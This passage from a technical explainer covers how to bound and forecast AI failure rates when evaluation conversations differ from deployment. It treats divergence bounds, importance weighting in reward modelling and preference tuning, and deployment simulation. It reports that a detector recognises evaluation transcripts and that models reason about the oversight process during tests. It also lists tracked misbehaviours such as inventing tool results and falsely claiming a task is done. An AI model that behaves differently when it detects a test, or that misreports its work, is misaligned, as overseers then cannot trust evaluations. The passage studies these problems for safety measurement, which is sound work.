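δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts, d is 1,601. With 100,000 texts from each distribution, the margin is about 2.5, which is larger than the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound therefore gives no strict guarantee at this sample size, even if the two distributions are identical. In practice, people drop the margin and treat the rest of the bound as an approximation.

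### The proxy A-distance

To approximate the divergence, one trains a classifier to tell source texts from target texts and converts its held-out error into a number called the proxy A-distance:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2 × classifier error)

The error is the average of the classifier's error rates on the two samples. The result is 0 for a classifier at chance and 2 for a perfect one. Half the result equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is the same lower bound on total variation as in the two-sample test.

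This number can be much smaller than the divergence in the theorem, because it measures how well one classifier can separate source from target, while the divergence depends on where two classifiers disagree. Suppose H contains only rules that compare a text's length with a threshold. Source texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 words, and all target texts have between 450 and 550. The share of texts above the best single threshold differs by 0.45 between source and target. But rules with thresholds at 450 and 550 disagree on the texts in between, which make up 10% of the source and all of the target, a difference of 0.9.

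The trained classifier may also be worse than the best one in its class, which is computationally intractable to find even for linear classifiers. The proxy is therefore a lower bound on a quantity for which the theorem requires an upper bound, so a small value guarantees nothing, although a large value is still cause for concern.

For OpenAI's traditional evaluations, the detector's two error rates, 1.1% and 5.38%, average 3.24%, which gives a large proxy A-distance of 1.87. The bound adds half of this distance, 0.935, to a filter's error on the evaluations. A filter with 2% error there could therefore have 95.5% error in production under the bound, before adding λ.

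This calculation assumes that the detector's verdicts count as a disagreement between two members of H, which is true if H contains both the detector and a filter that always gives the same answer. A narrower class that excludes the detector could have a smaller divergence, but λ may rise because fewer members could do well on both distributions. A narrow class is also hard to justify for language models. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the detector, and the same model had produced the transcripts, so any class that describes what this model can compute has to include the detector.

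### Rare failures

A small divergence doesn't guarantee that rare failures stay rare, because the bound adds the divergence to the source error. If a model fails once in 100,000 source texts and the divergence term is 0.01, the upper limit on the target failure rate is about 1%, a thousand times the source rate. To rule out a doubling, the divergence term and λ together would have to be below 1 in 100,000. Measuring a difference that small is impractical, because even for a single event that occurs about half the time, a standard error of 1 in 100,000 requires about five billion texts from each distribution.

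In the earlier example, where a request becomes ten times as common, the failure rate rises from 5 to 50 per 100,000. The total variation distance is only 0.0009, but the simpler additive bound still allows a failure rate of 95 per 100,000, which is 19 times the source rate.

Weights give limits that multiply the source rate instead of adding to it. Let A be the event that the model fails. Under covariate shift, its target probability is the source average of the weight, counting only failures. Replacing each weight by the largest possible weight gives

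Q(A) ≤ sup w · P(A)

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Q(A) ≤ √(E_P[w²] · P(A))

A safety case could use the first limit. If no weight exceeds 10, a rare failure can become at most ten times as common. The second limit is far weaker for rare events because of the square root. With a second moment of 10 and a source rate of 1 in 100,000, it allows a target rate of 1%.

The failure rate can actually rise almost a thousandfold. If the texts on which the model fails all have a weight of about 950 and all other texts have a weight of about 0.99, the second moment is 10 and the target failure rate is 0.95%.

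| What is known about the shift | Target failure rate, at most | Rise from 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 1.0% | 1,000-fold |
| Second moment of 10 | 1.0% | 1,000-fold |
| Embedding example with δ = 0.05 | 0.2% | 200-fold |
| No weight above 10 | 0.01% | 10-fold |

In the third row, the whole shift is known, and the effective sample size is 15% of the source sample, which would look acceptable in most reports. But the weights have no upper limit, and if the failures are concentrated in the texts most typical of the target, failures are 200 times as common in the target as in the source.

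These limits also require an upper bound on the weights or their second moment, but classifiers provide only lower bounds. The error rates of OpenAI's detector imply a second moment of at least 81, so for a failure seen once in 100,000 evaluation transcripts, the square-root formula could not guarantee a target rate below 2.8%. The true second moment could be much larger, which would make the guarantee correspondingly weaker.

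The source rate is uncertain too. If 1,000 transcripts contain no failures, the source rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With a second moment of 10, the bound then guarantees only that the target rate is below about 17%.

As with relative ratios, an evaluator can cap the weights at 10 by drawing a tenth of the graded texts from deployment. If 10,000 graded texts, including 1,000 deployed conversations, contain no failures, the failure rate is below 0.03% in the mixture the texts were drawn from and below 0.3% in deployment. But the 1,000 deployed conversations alone would give the same 0.3% bound, so in the worst case the other 9,000 grades do not tighten it.

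### Guarantees for weighted estimates

Other theorems bound the error of the weighted estimate itself. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, assume that the evaluator knows the weights exactly and that none exceeds M. If ρ is the second moment and n the number of source examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted estimate + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2ρ log(1/δ)/n)

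In the example of coding and personal advice, M is 3.5, ρ is 2.56 and n is 1,000. At 95% confidence, the two extra terms are 0.7 and 12.4 percentage points. Added to the weighted estimate of 4.4%, they guarantee only that the target failure rate is below 17.5%. A sharper version of the theorem uses the fact that a low failure rate means a low variance, and lowers this limit to about 9.5%. The standard error of 0.8 points suggests much more precision, but it relies on an approximation that can fail when a few large weights dominate.

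Cortes and colleagues also show that, for a class of models, the dependence on the second moment is unavoidable. With some fixed positive probability, the weighted estimate for at least one model in the class is off by √((ρ − 1)/(4n)) or more. However, this result requires the class to include a model that fails on every text. The plain weighted estimate for such a model is the average weight, and self-normalising would make it exactly right.

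When the weights have no upper limit but a finite second moment, a guarantee still exists, but its error margin shrinks more slowly, and halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of four times as many. The constants matter even more. In the embedding example with δ = 0.05, the margin is above 1 for 1,000 texts, even for the simplest class of models, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.2 million texts.

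This guarantee disappears when the second moment is infinite, and Cortes and colleagues showed the effect in an experiment. They trained weighted classifiers on source data drawn from normal distributions, and varied the ratio of the source's standard deviation to the target's. The second moment is finite only if this ratio is above about 0.71. The classifier learned quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. A source narrower than the target is therefore much more dangerous than a broader one, which is a reason to make evaluation prompts more varied than expected use.

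The experiments also tested two ways to trade some bias for less variance. Capping the largest 1% of the weights only made the classifier worse. Grouping examples with similar weights and giving each group its average weight worked better, and the classifier learned faster than with the exact weights.

### Unbounded and estimated ratios

An evaluator who has only text must estimate the weights, and recent work tries to include the resulting error in the guarantee. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, allow ratios that are unbounded and unknown. Their method estimates the relative density ratio, caps it just below its upper bound and converts it back into an ordinary weight. The cap keeps the converted weights from becoming enormous, and it loosens as the sample grows, so the bias it introduces eventually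 disappears.

The error of a predictor trained with these weights falls almost as fast as if the true ratio were known, provided that the unlabelled samples are much larger than the labelled one. For the least smooth ratios that the theorem covers, the size of each unlabelled sample has to grow as the square of the number of labels. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled texts require a million unlabelled texts from the source and another million from deployment. A developer may have a million deployed conversations, but evaluators rarely write a million test prompts.

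The theorem formally covers any ratio with a finite moment of some order above two. But its bound on the error in the weights shrinks with more data only if a moment of some order above four is finite, which is a stronger condition than finite variance. The theorem also assumes that the relative ratio belongs to a particular space of smooth functions, and nobody knows how to check this for conversations. The theory for classifier-based ratios has a similar difficulty because, according to Liu and colleagues, it typically assumes that the true ratio has a simple parametric form.

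Other recent work changes the classifier's training loss. The logistic loss barely penalises errors in large weights, so *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) derives losses that prioritise accuracy on large ratios over small ones. These losses target the weights that matter most in the bounds above, but they cannot make up for source texts missing from the sample.

Yu, Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give a more encouraging result for training. They bound how far a trained predictor falls short of the best one. Under a condition on the true risk, the error of the estimated ratio enters this bound only as its fourth power, so halving the error would cut its contribution by a factor of 16. Slightly wrong weights can still produce nearly the right predictor. An estimated failure rate is more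 sensitive to weight error. Its bias is the average of the weight error times the failure rate, so halving the weight error only halves the bias.

### When the right answer has changed

None of the weighted guarantees covers a change in the correct response to a given request. Suppose 30% of requests ask about medication doses. In the source, graders labelled these as requests to refuse, but the target is a product for hospital pharmacists, who should get an answer. If the requests have the same wording and frequencies in both settings, every weight is 1, the divergence is zero, and no test on the text can detect the shift.

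A filter with a 2% error on the source is now wrong on 28% to 32% of target requests, depending on where its original mistakes lie. The HΔH bound accounts for this through λ, the best filter's combined error on the source and target. Any decision a filter makes about a dose question is wrong in one of the two settings, so every filter has a combined error of at least 0.3. If the best filter makes no other mistakes, λ is 0.3 and the bound is 2% + 0 + 30% = 32%. The bound is informative here only because λ is known. An evaluator with unlabelled pharmacy requests would measure a divergence of zero and might assume that λ was also small.

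The omitted-variable bound described earlier has the same weakness, since its main terms depend on information outside the text.

Enabe and Provasi show that such a change can invalidate a formal guarantee. They combined estimated weights with an upper bound on the target error that was meant to hold with 95% confidence, and tested it on census and bank marketing records. In three of their six comparisons, the share of positive labels was roughly stable and the bound held in all ten runs. In the other three, the share moved by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.42, and the bound held in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, respectively.

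They attribute the failures to a changed relation between inputs and labels. That is plausible, but the share of positive labels can also change because the inputs do, and the weights should correct for that. Clipping the weights at 5, as they did, can also make a weighted error too low. Six comparisons are too few to separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the limits had a median of about 0.30 across the six comparisons, so they looked informative even where they were wrong.

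### What no method can do without target labels

A cleverer use of the unlabelled target texts might seem to be a way around the divergence term. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine one such proposal, by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh. It builds on the discrepancy distance, which extends the HΔH-divergence from yes/no errors to other losses L:

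disc(P, Q) = max |E_P[L(h, h′)] − E_Q[L(h, h′)]|, over all h and h′ in H

For yes/no decisions, this measure is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. The proposed method weights the source sample to bring it as close as possible to the target sample by this measure, then trains on the weighted sample.

Two examples show that the result can be perfect or disastrous. Suppose each request has a score between 0 and 1, and a filter allows requests below a threshold and refuses the rest. Source scores are spread evenly, while all target scores are above 0.95. In the source, the right decision is to allow every request except those scoring between 0.85 and 0.95.

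Without weights, the best threshold is 0.85, because it is wrong only on the top 5% of source requests. Those are the requests that resemble the target, so if the correct decisions are the same for source and target, the filter is wrong on every target request. Weighting gives the top 5% more influence, which moves the best threshold to 1 and eliminates the error.

Now suppose the right decision for the target requests is to refuse. The unweighted filter is then always right, and the weighted one is always wrong. The source labels and both sets of inputs are the same as before, so the evaluator can't tell from the data which case applies. λ is small in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.05.

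Weighting can also either reduce or increase target error on real data. When Enabe and Provasi trained income predictors on one US state for use in another, weighting reduced the target error for four pairs of states and increased it for the fifth.

The second example violates the covariate shift assumption, since the same scores require different decisions in source and target. Adding the assumption doesn't solve the problem, because Ben-David and colleagues can alter the example so that no exact input occurs in both distributions. Covariate shift then holds trivially, since no input has two different answers, but both versions of the target labels remain possible. Long conversations are similar, since two samples of them rarely share an exact text. Any pattern of failures in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift at the level of the full text.

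Their two theorems generalize the argument. Under covariate shift, neither a small λ nor a small divergence is enough on its own to guarantee success. For each case, they construct two possible sets of target labels that give the learner identical data. Any predictor's errors on the two sets add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% on one of them. This holds for any method and any sample size. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

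The theorems are consistent with the guarantees for bounded weights, because in the altered examples target texts have no counterpart in the source and their weights are infinite. An upper limit on the weights rules such cases out, and weighting then works if covariate shift holds. The evaluator therefore has to justify either that λ and the divergence are both small, or that covariate shift holds and the weights are bounded. Unlabelled text can refute a claim of small divergence or bounded weights, but it can't establish a small λ or covariate shift.

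### Ranking shifts with a loose bound

Even if the values of these bounds are useless, one can argue that they rank sources correctly, so a source with a smaller divergence from the target should predict it better. The oldest evidence on language data comes from the paper that introduced the original bound. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of four other kinds of product as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound exceeded the error rate of random guessing. The more distant sources did, however, produce higher errors on clothing.

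The bound also helped in choosing how to weight source and target data when some labelled clothing reviews were available. The relative weight that minimised the approximate bound gave a low error in the tests. For a setting close to the one tested, the bound implies that with more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews, it is better to ignore the source data, however much there is.

This is a favourable case because λ was small for every source. Words such as "excellent" and "disappointing" mean much the same in reviews of novels and shirts, so one classifier could do well across products. When λ differs between sources, the source with the smallest divergence may not be the best.

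The evidence on current language models is more limited. When Williams and colleagues simulated deployments, their forecasts of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent production traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The theory predicts this order, but the comparison covers only two sources, and the researchers did not measure the divergence of either.

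Other results count against the defence. In the study of user prompts described earlier, the embeddings showed a slightly larger shift over time than between user groups, but the shift over time did much less harm to models trained on source prompts. This evidence is indirect because the study measured embedding similarity rather than the HΔH-divergence, though embedding similarity is the kind of measure people compute in practice.

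Large shifts are another problem because the divergence term can't exceed 1. OpenAI's detector recognised nearly every transcript in each category of traditional evaluation, from competition mathematics to tests for scheming, so half the proxy A-distance lies between 0.935 and 0.946 for all of them. But the share of transcripts in which the model reasoned about the oversight process ranged from 0.84% to 76% across the same evaluations. A developer could therefore hardly use the divergence to choose between them.

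## Importance weights in reward modelling and preference tuning

Developers can also use density ratios in training to weight each example. In reward modelling they can compute the ratio exactly, without classifier errors or missing features, so the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues come close to testing how well weighting works when the ratio is correct.

### Why a reward model goes stale

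In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pairs of replies that people judge come from a language model, π₁, that a developer has fine-tuned on example replies. The reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score R. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

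The developer then trains the policy, which starts as a copy of π₁, to write replies that score highly. A penalty on the KL divergence from π₁ discourages large changes, but the policy still drifts from π₁, while the reward model was trained only on replies from π₁. Eventually this leads to overoptimisation, where the scores keep rising but people no longer find the replies better, and may find them worse.

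Ackermann and colleagues explain this with Shimodaira's result on models that are too simple to be exactly right. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences everywhere, training on pairs from π₁ finds the parameters that work best for π₁'s replies. Different parameters work best for a later policy's replies, and collecting more pairs from π₁ doesn't lead to them.

### The pairwise weight

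The source here consists of pairs of replies from π₁, and the target consists of pairs from the current policy π_i. The prompts and the people judging the replies are the same for both, so their probabilities cancel. With y_w for the preferred reply and y_l for the rejected one, the weight is

w = [π_i(y_w | x) · π_i(y_l | x)] / [π₁(y_w | x) · π₁(y_l | x)]

The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight. In the first round every weight is 1.
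2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples with this reward model, measuring the KL penalty from the policy at the start of the round instead of from π₁.
3. Compute new weights for the same pairs, and reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the reward that a partial reply will earn.

This requires no new labels. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight processors, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

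In theory the reward model should be refitted after every policy update, but refitting it less often gave better final results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that this is because the value network is too inaccurate just after each reset.

The first test of the method was a toy problem in which the policy picks a point in a plane. The true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was too simple to fit it. Ordinary training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Three rounds with the exact importance weights produced a policy close to the best possible one.

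Importance weighting is much harder for text replies, because the divergence for a pair is twice that for a single reply. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labelled pairs. If the policy diverges from π₁ by 6.3 nats per reply, the divergence for a pair is 12.6 nats, and the full dataset has an effective sample size of at most about one. Their paper plots results for divergences of tens of nats.

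The paper's error bound leads to the same conclusion. It grows in proportion to W, the largest possible weight. At 95% confidence, one term alone exceeds the largest possible loss once W is above about 194. Two replies of 106 tokens each reach that weight if the new policy makes each token only about 2.5% more likely on average.

### A gold model in place of people

Human labels are expensive, so the language experiments used a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement. This model labelled the higher-scoring reply in every pair as the preferred one. It also evaluated the final policies by comparing their replies with reference replies from the dataset. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests.

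| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The figures are win rates against the reference replies. The first row gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other figures come from single runs. On the summaries, three rounds used as many training samples as ordinary training, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. On the chatbot task, the gains were only about three points.

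The same gold model provides the labels and the final evaluation, so these results show how highly that model rates each policy. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 70.4% after three rounds, so the gain doesn't depend on one gold model.

### Weights that are almost equal

The method clearly helps, but the weights in the language experiments hardly differ. Ackermann and colleagues used a relative ratio that caps the raw weight at 10, then raised it to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair with a log ratio of −100, which the new policy would essentially never write, still has a weight of about 0.90.

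If every pair has a log ratio above −100, the effective sample size is at least 99.7% of the full sample. This means that the reward model is still learning almost entirely from π₁'s distribution, even though the result looks excellent by the usual diagnostic.

An exponent of 0.001 gives the geometric mean of the token ratios for 1,000 tokens, so the paper is wrong to describe it as approximately the geometric mean for the chatbot replies of 106 tokens. The geometric mean requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094, for one reply and about 0.0047 for both replies in a pair. With an exponent of 0.0047, the pair with a log ratio of −100 would have a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.90.

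Ackermann and colleagues also tested larger exponents on the summaries, with one run each and two rounds of training.

| Exponent | Weight at a log ratio of −100 | Weight at a log ratio of +10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, with the cap | 0.90 | 1.002 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 72.2% |
| Ordinary training | – | – | 64.4% |

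Every setting beats ordinary training by at least 5.6 points, including those with almost uniform weights. As the weights move away from 1, the win rate goes down, up and down again, by amounts that different random seeds could explain. If the weights were responsible for the gain, one would expect a clearer trend.

### What explains the gain

The ablations point to another cause, the change in the KL penalty's reference point. In a single run on the summaries, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting the value network and optimiser raised it to only 60.0%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

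The new reference point alone therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. It lets the policy move further from π₁ in total while limiting how far it moves in each round. Weakening the ordinary penalty also improved the gold score, but by less than the full method did.

That leaves one point after two rounds and about four after three for the retrained reward model. Those points can't be credited to the weights, because none of the ablations retrains the reward model with every weight set to 1. Retraining could help without any weighting, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the old model by the end of a round, and a new model probably has somewhat different errors. Ackermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining several reward models improved alignment, possibly for a similar reason.

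The experiments therefore support retraining in rounds with a moving reference point, but they don't show that density ratios correct a stale reward model for text. Running the same schedule with uniform weights, over several seeds, would test directly whether they do.

### Estimated weights from losses and rewards

In other cases the developer doesn't know the ratio. The training data may come from one group of users and the deployed model may serve another, and no one has a probability for either group's preferences. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, estimate weights for this case. Their method, IW-DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a reply through the policy π_θ and the model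 it started from, π_ref:

r(x, y) = b · log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

where b is a constant. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

IW-DPO needs a small validation set of labelled pairs from the target distribution. It represents each pair by either its loss or its two rewards, estimates the density ratio between the training and validation sets from these values, and weights the training losses by that ratio. Because the losses and rewards change as the policy learns, the method re-estimates the weights during training.

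This approach comes from image classification. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) tested it on images with deliberately corrupted labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, classic importance weighting reached 44% accuracy. Fitting weights once on the losses gave 76%, and three versions that updated such weights during training gave 75% to 80%. Losses are informative in this setting because mislabelled images usually have high losses. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) develops the approach further and attributes its adaptability to estimating the weights with deep models.

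When a single loss value is used as the representation, correct weights give the right average loss for the target. This follows from the error formula for representations, because the outcome is the loss itself. But training follows the gradient, and two pairs with the same loss can move the parameters in different directions. Both pairs get the same weight, even if only one is relevant to the target.

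This problem affects every pair at the start of training. The policy then equals π_ref, so all rewards are 0, all losses are log 2 and all weights are 1. The weights can separate relevant pairs from irrelevant ones only after the policy has learned to treat them differently.

Lodkaew and colleagues simulated three shifts, which their poster sets out:

| Target | What they added to the training data | What changes |
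|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless replies | Helpful but harmful replies | The replies |
| Preference labels reflecting Indian culture | Labels reflecting American culture | The labels |
| Science questions | Science fiction questions | The prompts |

In each case, the training data already contains some examples of the target kind, which keeps the weights bounded. If a fifth of the training data follows the target distribution, no exact weight can exceed 5, for the same reason that a relative ratio has a ceiling. But if the remaining examples are entirely different from the target, the exact weights are 5 for that fifth and 0 for the rest, so 10,000 pairs give an effective sample size of only 2,000.

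Overall, IW-DPO improved the win rate by about 4% over standard DPO. The gain was smaller for the cultural labels than for the other two shifts. One possible reason is that the two rewards, as the poster defines them, don't include the label. If the order of the replies doesn't reveal which one people preferred, the same two replies produce the same rewards whether an American or an Indian judged them. The version that uses the loss does include the label.

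Performance declined as the shift became more severe. This is expected if more severe shifts leave fewer relevant pairs, since weighting can't replace the missing ones. The choice of density ratio estimator made little difference, which isn't surprising when each estimator only has to compare one or two numbers per pair. We can infer little from this about how the estimators would compare on embeddings of long conversations.

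The simulated shifts are a favourable case for weighting, because the developer already has labelled pairs from the target and knows that the training data contains similar ones. The developer could also train directly on the validation pairs, and would need to know whether weighting works better. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* deals with the related problem of preference data generated by language models, and uses classifiers to score how well each example matches the preferences of the human target population.

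### Clipped ratios in preference tuning

DPO also has a version of the stale-data problem, because it keeps learning from replies that π_ref generated even when the policy has moved far from π_ref. *Weighted Preference Optimization*, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues used as a baseline, weights each pair by the probability of its replies under the current policy. This weight leaves out the denominator of the ratio, so it is correct only if the source model gave every reply the same probability. In their results, the method beat plain DPO in three of six comparisons and lost in the other three.

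*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the full ratio for both replies, with the current policy as the target. It caps the weight because the variance would otherwise be extreme. (The printed formula has "max", but the cap it describes requires a minimum.) In an example with four possible replies, weighting kept the DPO regulariser closely aligned with a true KL penalty. Without weights, the two could point in opposite directions once the policy had moved far enough.

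They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries, again with a gold model as judge. Under a weak penalty, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version didn't. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's replies to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, averaged over three seeds.

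This is better evidence that weights matter in training than the reward-modelling experiments, because plain DPO is the same method without weights. But the weights don't seem to work by accurately representing the policy's distribution. Under the weak penalty, training settled at a divergence of about 30 nats per reply, or 60 per pair. The exact weights would then have a second moment of at least 10²⁶, and no dataset would be large enough for a reliable estimate based on them. The cap on the weights that worked best in the tests was about 2.7.

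Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average ratio fell during training, so more and more pairs had weights close to zero and stopped affecting the policy. They compare this to early stopping. The training data no longer contains the kinds of replies the policy writes, and the weights limit how much the policy learns from it. This can be useful in training, but an evaluator who saw the same fall in the average weight would have to conclude that the estimate was unreliable.

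### Weighting whole replies or single tokens

A weight can apply to a whole reply or vary from token to token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example solutions before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B wrote the examples, so it is the source, and the model in training is the target. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers.

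The sequence-level version of PEAR weights every token by the ratio for the whole solution. The token-level version weights each token by the product of the ratios for the tokens after it, so a token counts for less if the model being trained would be unlikely to continue as the example does. The block-level version gives neighbouring tokens within a block the same weight.

Weighting a token by what follows it seems to conflict with an earlier result. The later factors average 1 over the source, so they should add only noise to the loss on an earlier token. Keeping only the correct solutions changes this. Averaged over the correct solutions that share the same opening, the exact product of the later factors is

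P(target model finishes correctly | opening) / P(source model finishes correctly | opening)

The weight then favours openings from which the model in training has a good chance of reaching the answer. The weights in the experiments only approximate this. Zhang and colleagues limit each token's log ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, so a token that the model would almost never write counts the same as one that it is 8% less likely to write. They also discount distant tokens and limit the final weight to between about 0.00005 and 148.

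The next table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems after all models went through the same reinforcement learning. The single-token method weights each token only by its own ratio.

| Qwen3 base model | No weights | Single-token ratio | Ratios of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 1.7B | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| 4B | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| 8B | 36% | 30% | 41% |

The single-token ratio has by far the lowest variance of these weights, but it did worse than unweighted fine-tuning at three of the four sizes. All three versions of PEAR beat unweighted fine-tuning, and the sequence-level version was highly effective despite its simplicity. The extra detail of token-level weights may therefore matter less than accounting for the rest of the solution.

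A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek gained the most, with its average accuracy rising from 14% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater mismatch between that model and the examples. After unweighted fine-tuning, its accuracy was only 1% on two sets of competition problems, so much of the gain may come from avoiding the damage that unweighted fine-tuning does.

They also replaced the source probabilities with those of Qwen3-32B, which hadn't written the examples. On logic puzzles, this worked as well as using the exact source model when each model had one attempt per puzzle. A rough measure of which solutions suit a model seems to be enough to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

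### Whether weights affect large models at all

Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that importance weights had little lasting effect on deep networks. If a network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly, it can do so whatever the weights are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Zhai and colleagues that reweighting gives the same result as ordinary training for large linear models trained to zero error.

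The logistic loss, which reward models and DPO both use, makes this worse. Let m be the margin, the score of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. For large m the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.3. That matters when margins are around 1, but hardly at all when they are around 100. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* attributes the problem to this kind of loss, not the size of the network, and shows that losses that decline more slowly restore the effect of the weights. With a loss of 1/m, for example, a pair with a weight of 10 needs a margin ten times as large as a pair with a weight of 1 to reach the same weighted loss, however large the margins are.

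In practice, training often stops long before a model fits every example. Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, and Nguyen and colleagues for one or two, which may be why their importance weights had an effect.

Ge and colleagues make a separate argument that doesn't depend on perfect fit. If the model can represent the true relation between inputs and outcomes, the same parameters are best for both source and target. Ordinary training then finds them, and weights only add variance. They prove that in this case, given enough data, no method that uses labelled source data can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even if the density ratio is unbounded.

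In their linear regression example, the means of d independent input features shift by α in total while their spread stays the same, and the error on the target is proportional to (α² + d)/n. In the earlier embedding example with 768 coordinates and δ = 0.2, α² is about 31, so the shift raises the error of an ordinary regression by only about 4%, even though the exact weights have a second moment of 2 × 10¹³.

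Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough for this case to be a reasonable approximation. That is doubtful for reward models, because a larger network doesn't remove the Bradley–Terry assumption. Suppose a third of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, however large the network. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that many alignment algorithms are highly sensitive to errors in the assumed preference model, and propose an algorithm that remains consistent if either that model or the reference policy is correct.

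Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, ordinary training can converge to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data, while weighted training finds the right ones. But their guarantee for weighted training requires a bounded density ratio, and a larger bound requires more data. Weights are therefore most useful when the model is too simple and the shift is modest, as in the toy problem with four hidden units. Reward models for text may well be too simple, but the shift is large after a long round of training.

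Model size does not affect a weighted failure rate, because calculating the rate involves no training. In the coding and personal advice example, the correct weights lower the estimate from 8.4% to 4.4%. Raising those weights to the power of 0.001, as in the reward-modelling experiments, would leave the estimate at 8.4%.

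## Predicting deployed behaviour from other conversations

Most evaluators never learn how accurate their estimate of a deployed failure rate was. OpenAI can check because it sees both its own tests and the later traffic. Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, then counted the cases after release. Their forecasts weight every sampled conversation equally instead of using density ratios, so the results show how much error remains when an evaluator chooses a realistic source of conversations but doesn't reweight it.

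### How deployment simulation works

The forecast for a new model starts from conversations that users had with an earlier one.

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from past traffic and keep each conversation up to that message. This text is the prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to resemble production.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
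4. For each tracked category, a grader labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or poor conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded every category, using a separate prompt for each. Because the same graders measure the forecast and the outcome, a grader that misses half of all cases in both leaves their ratio unchanged. The comparison tests whether rates in one set of conversations predict rates in another, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels are right.

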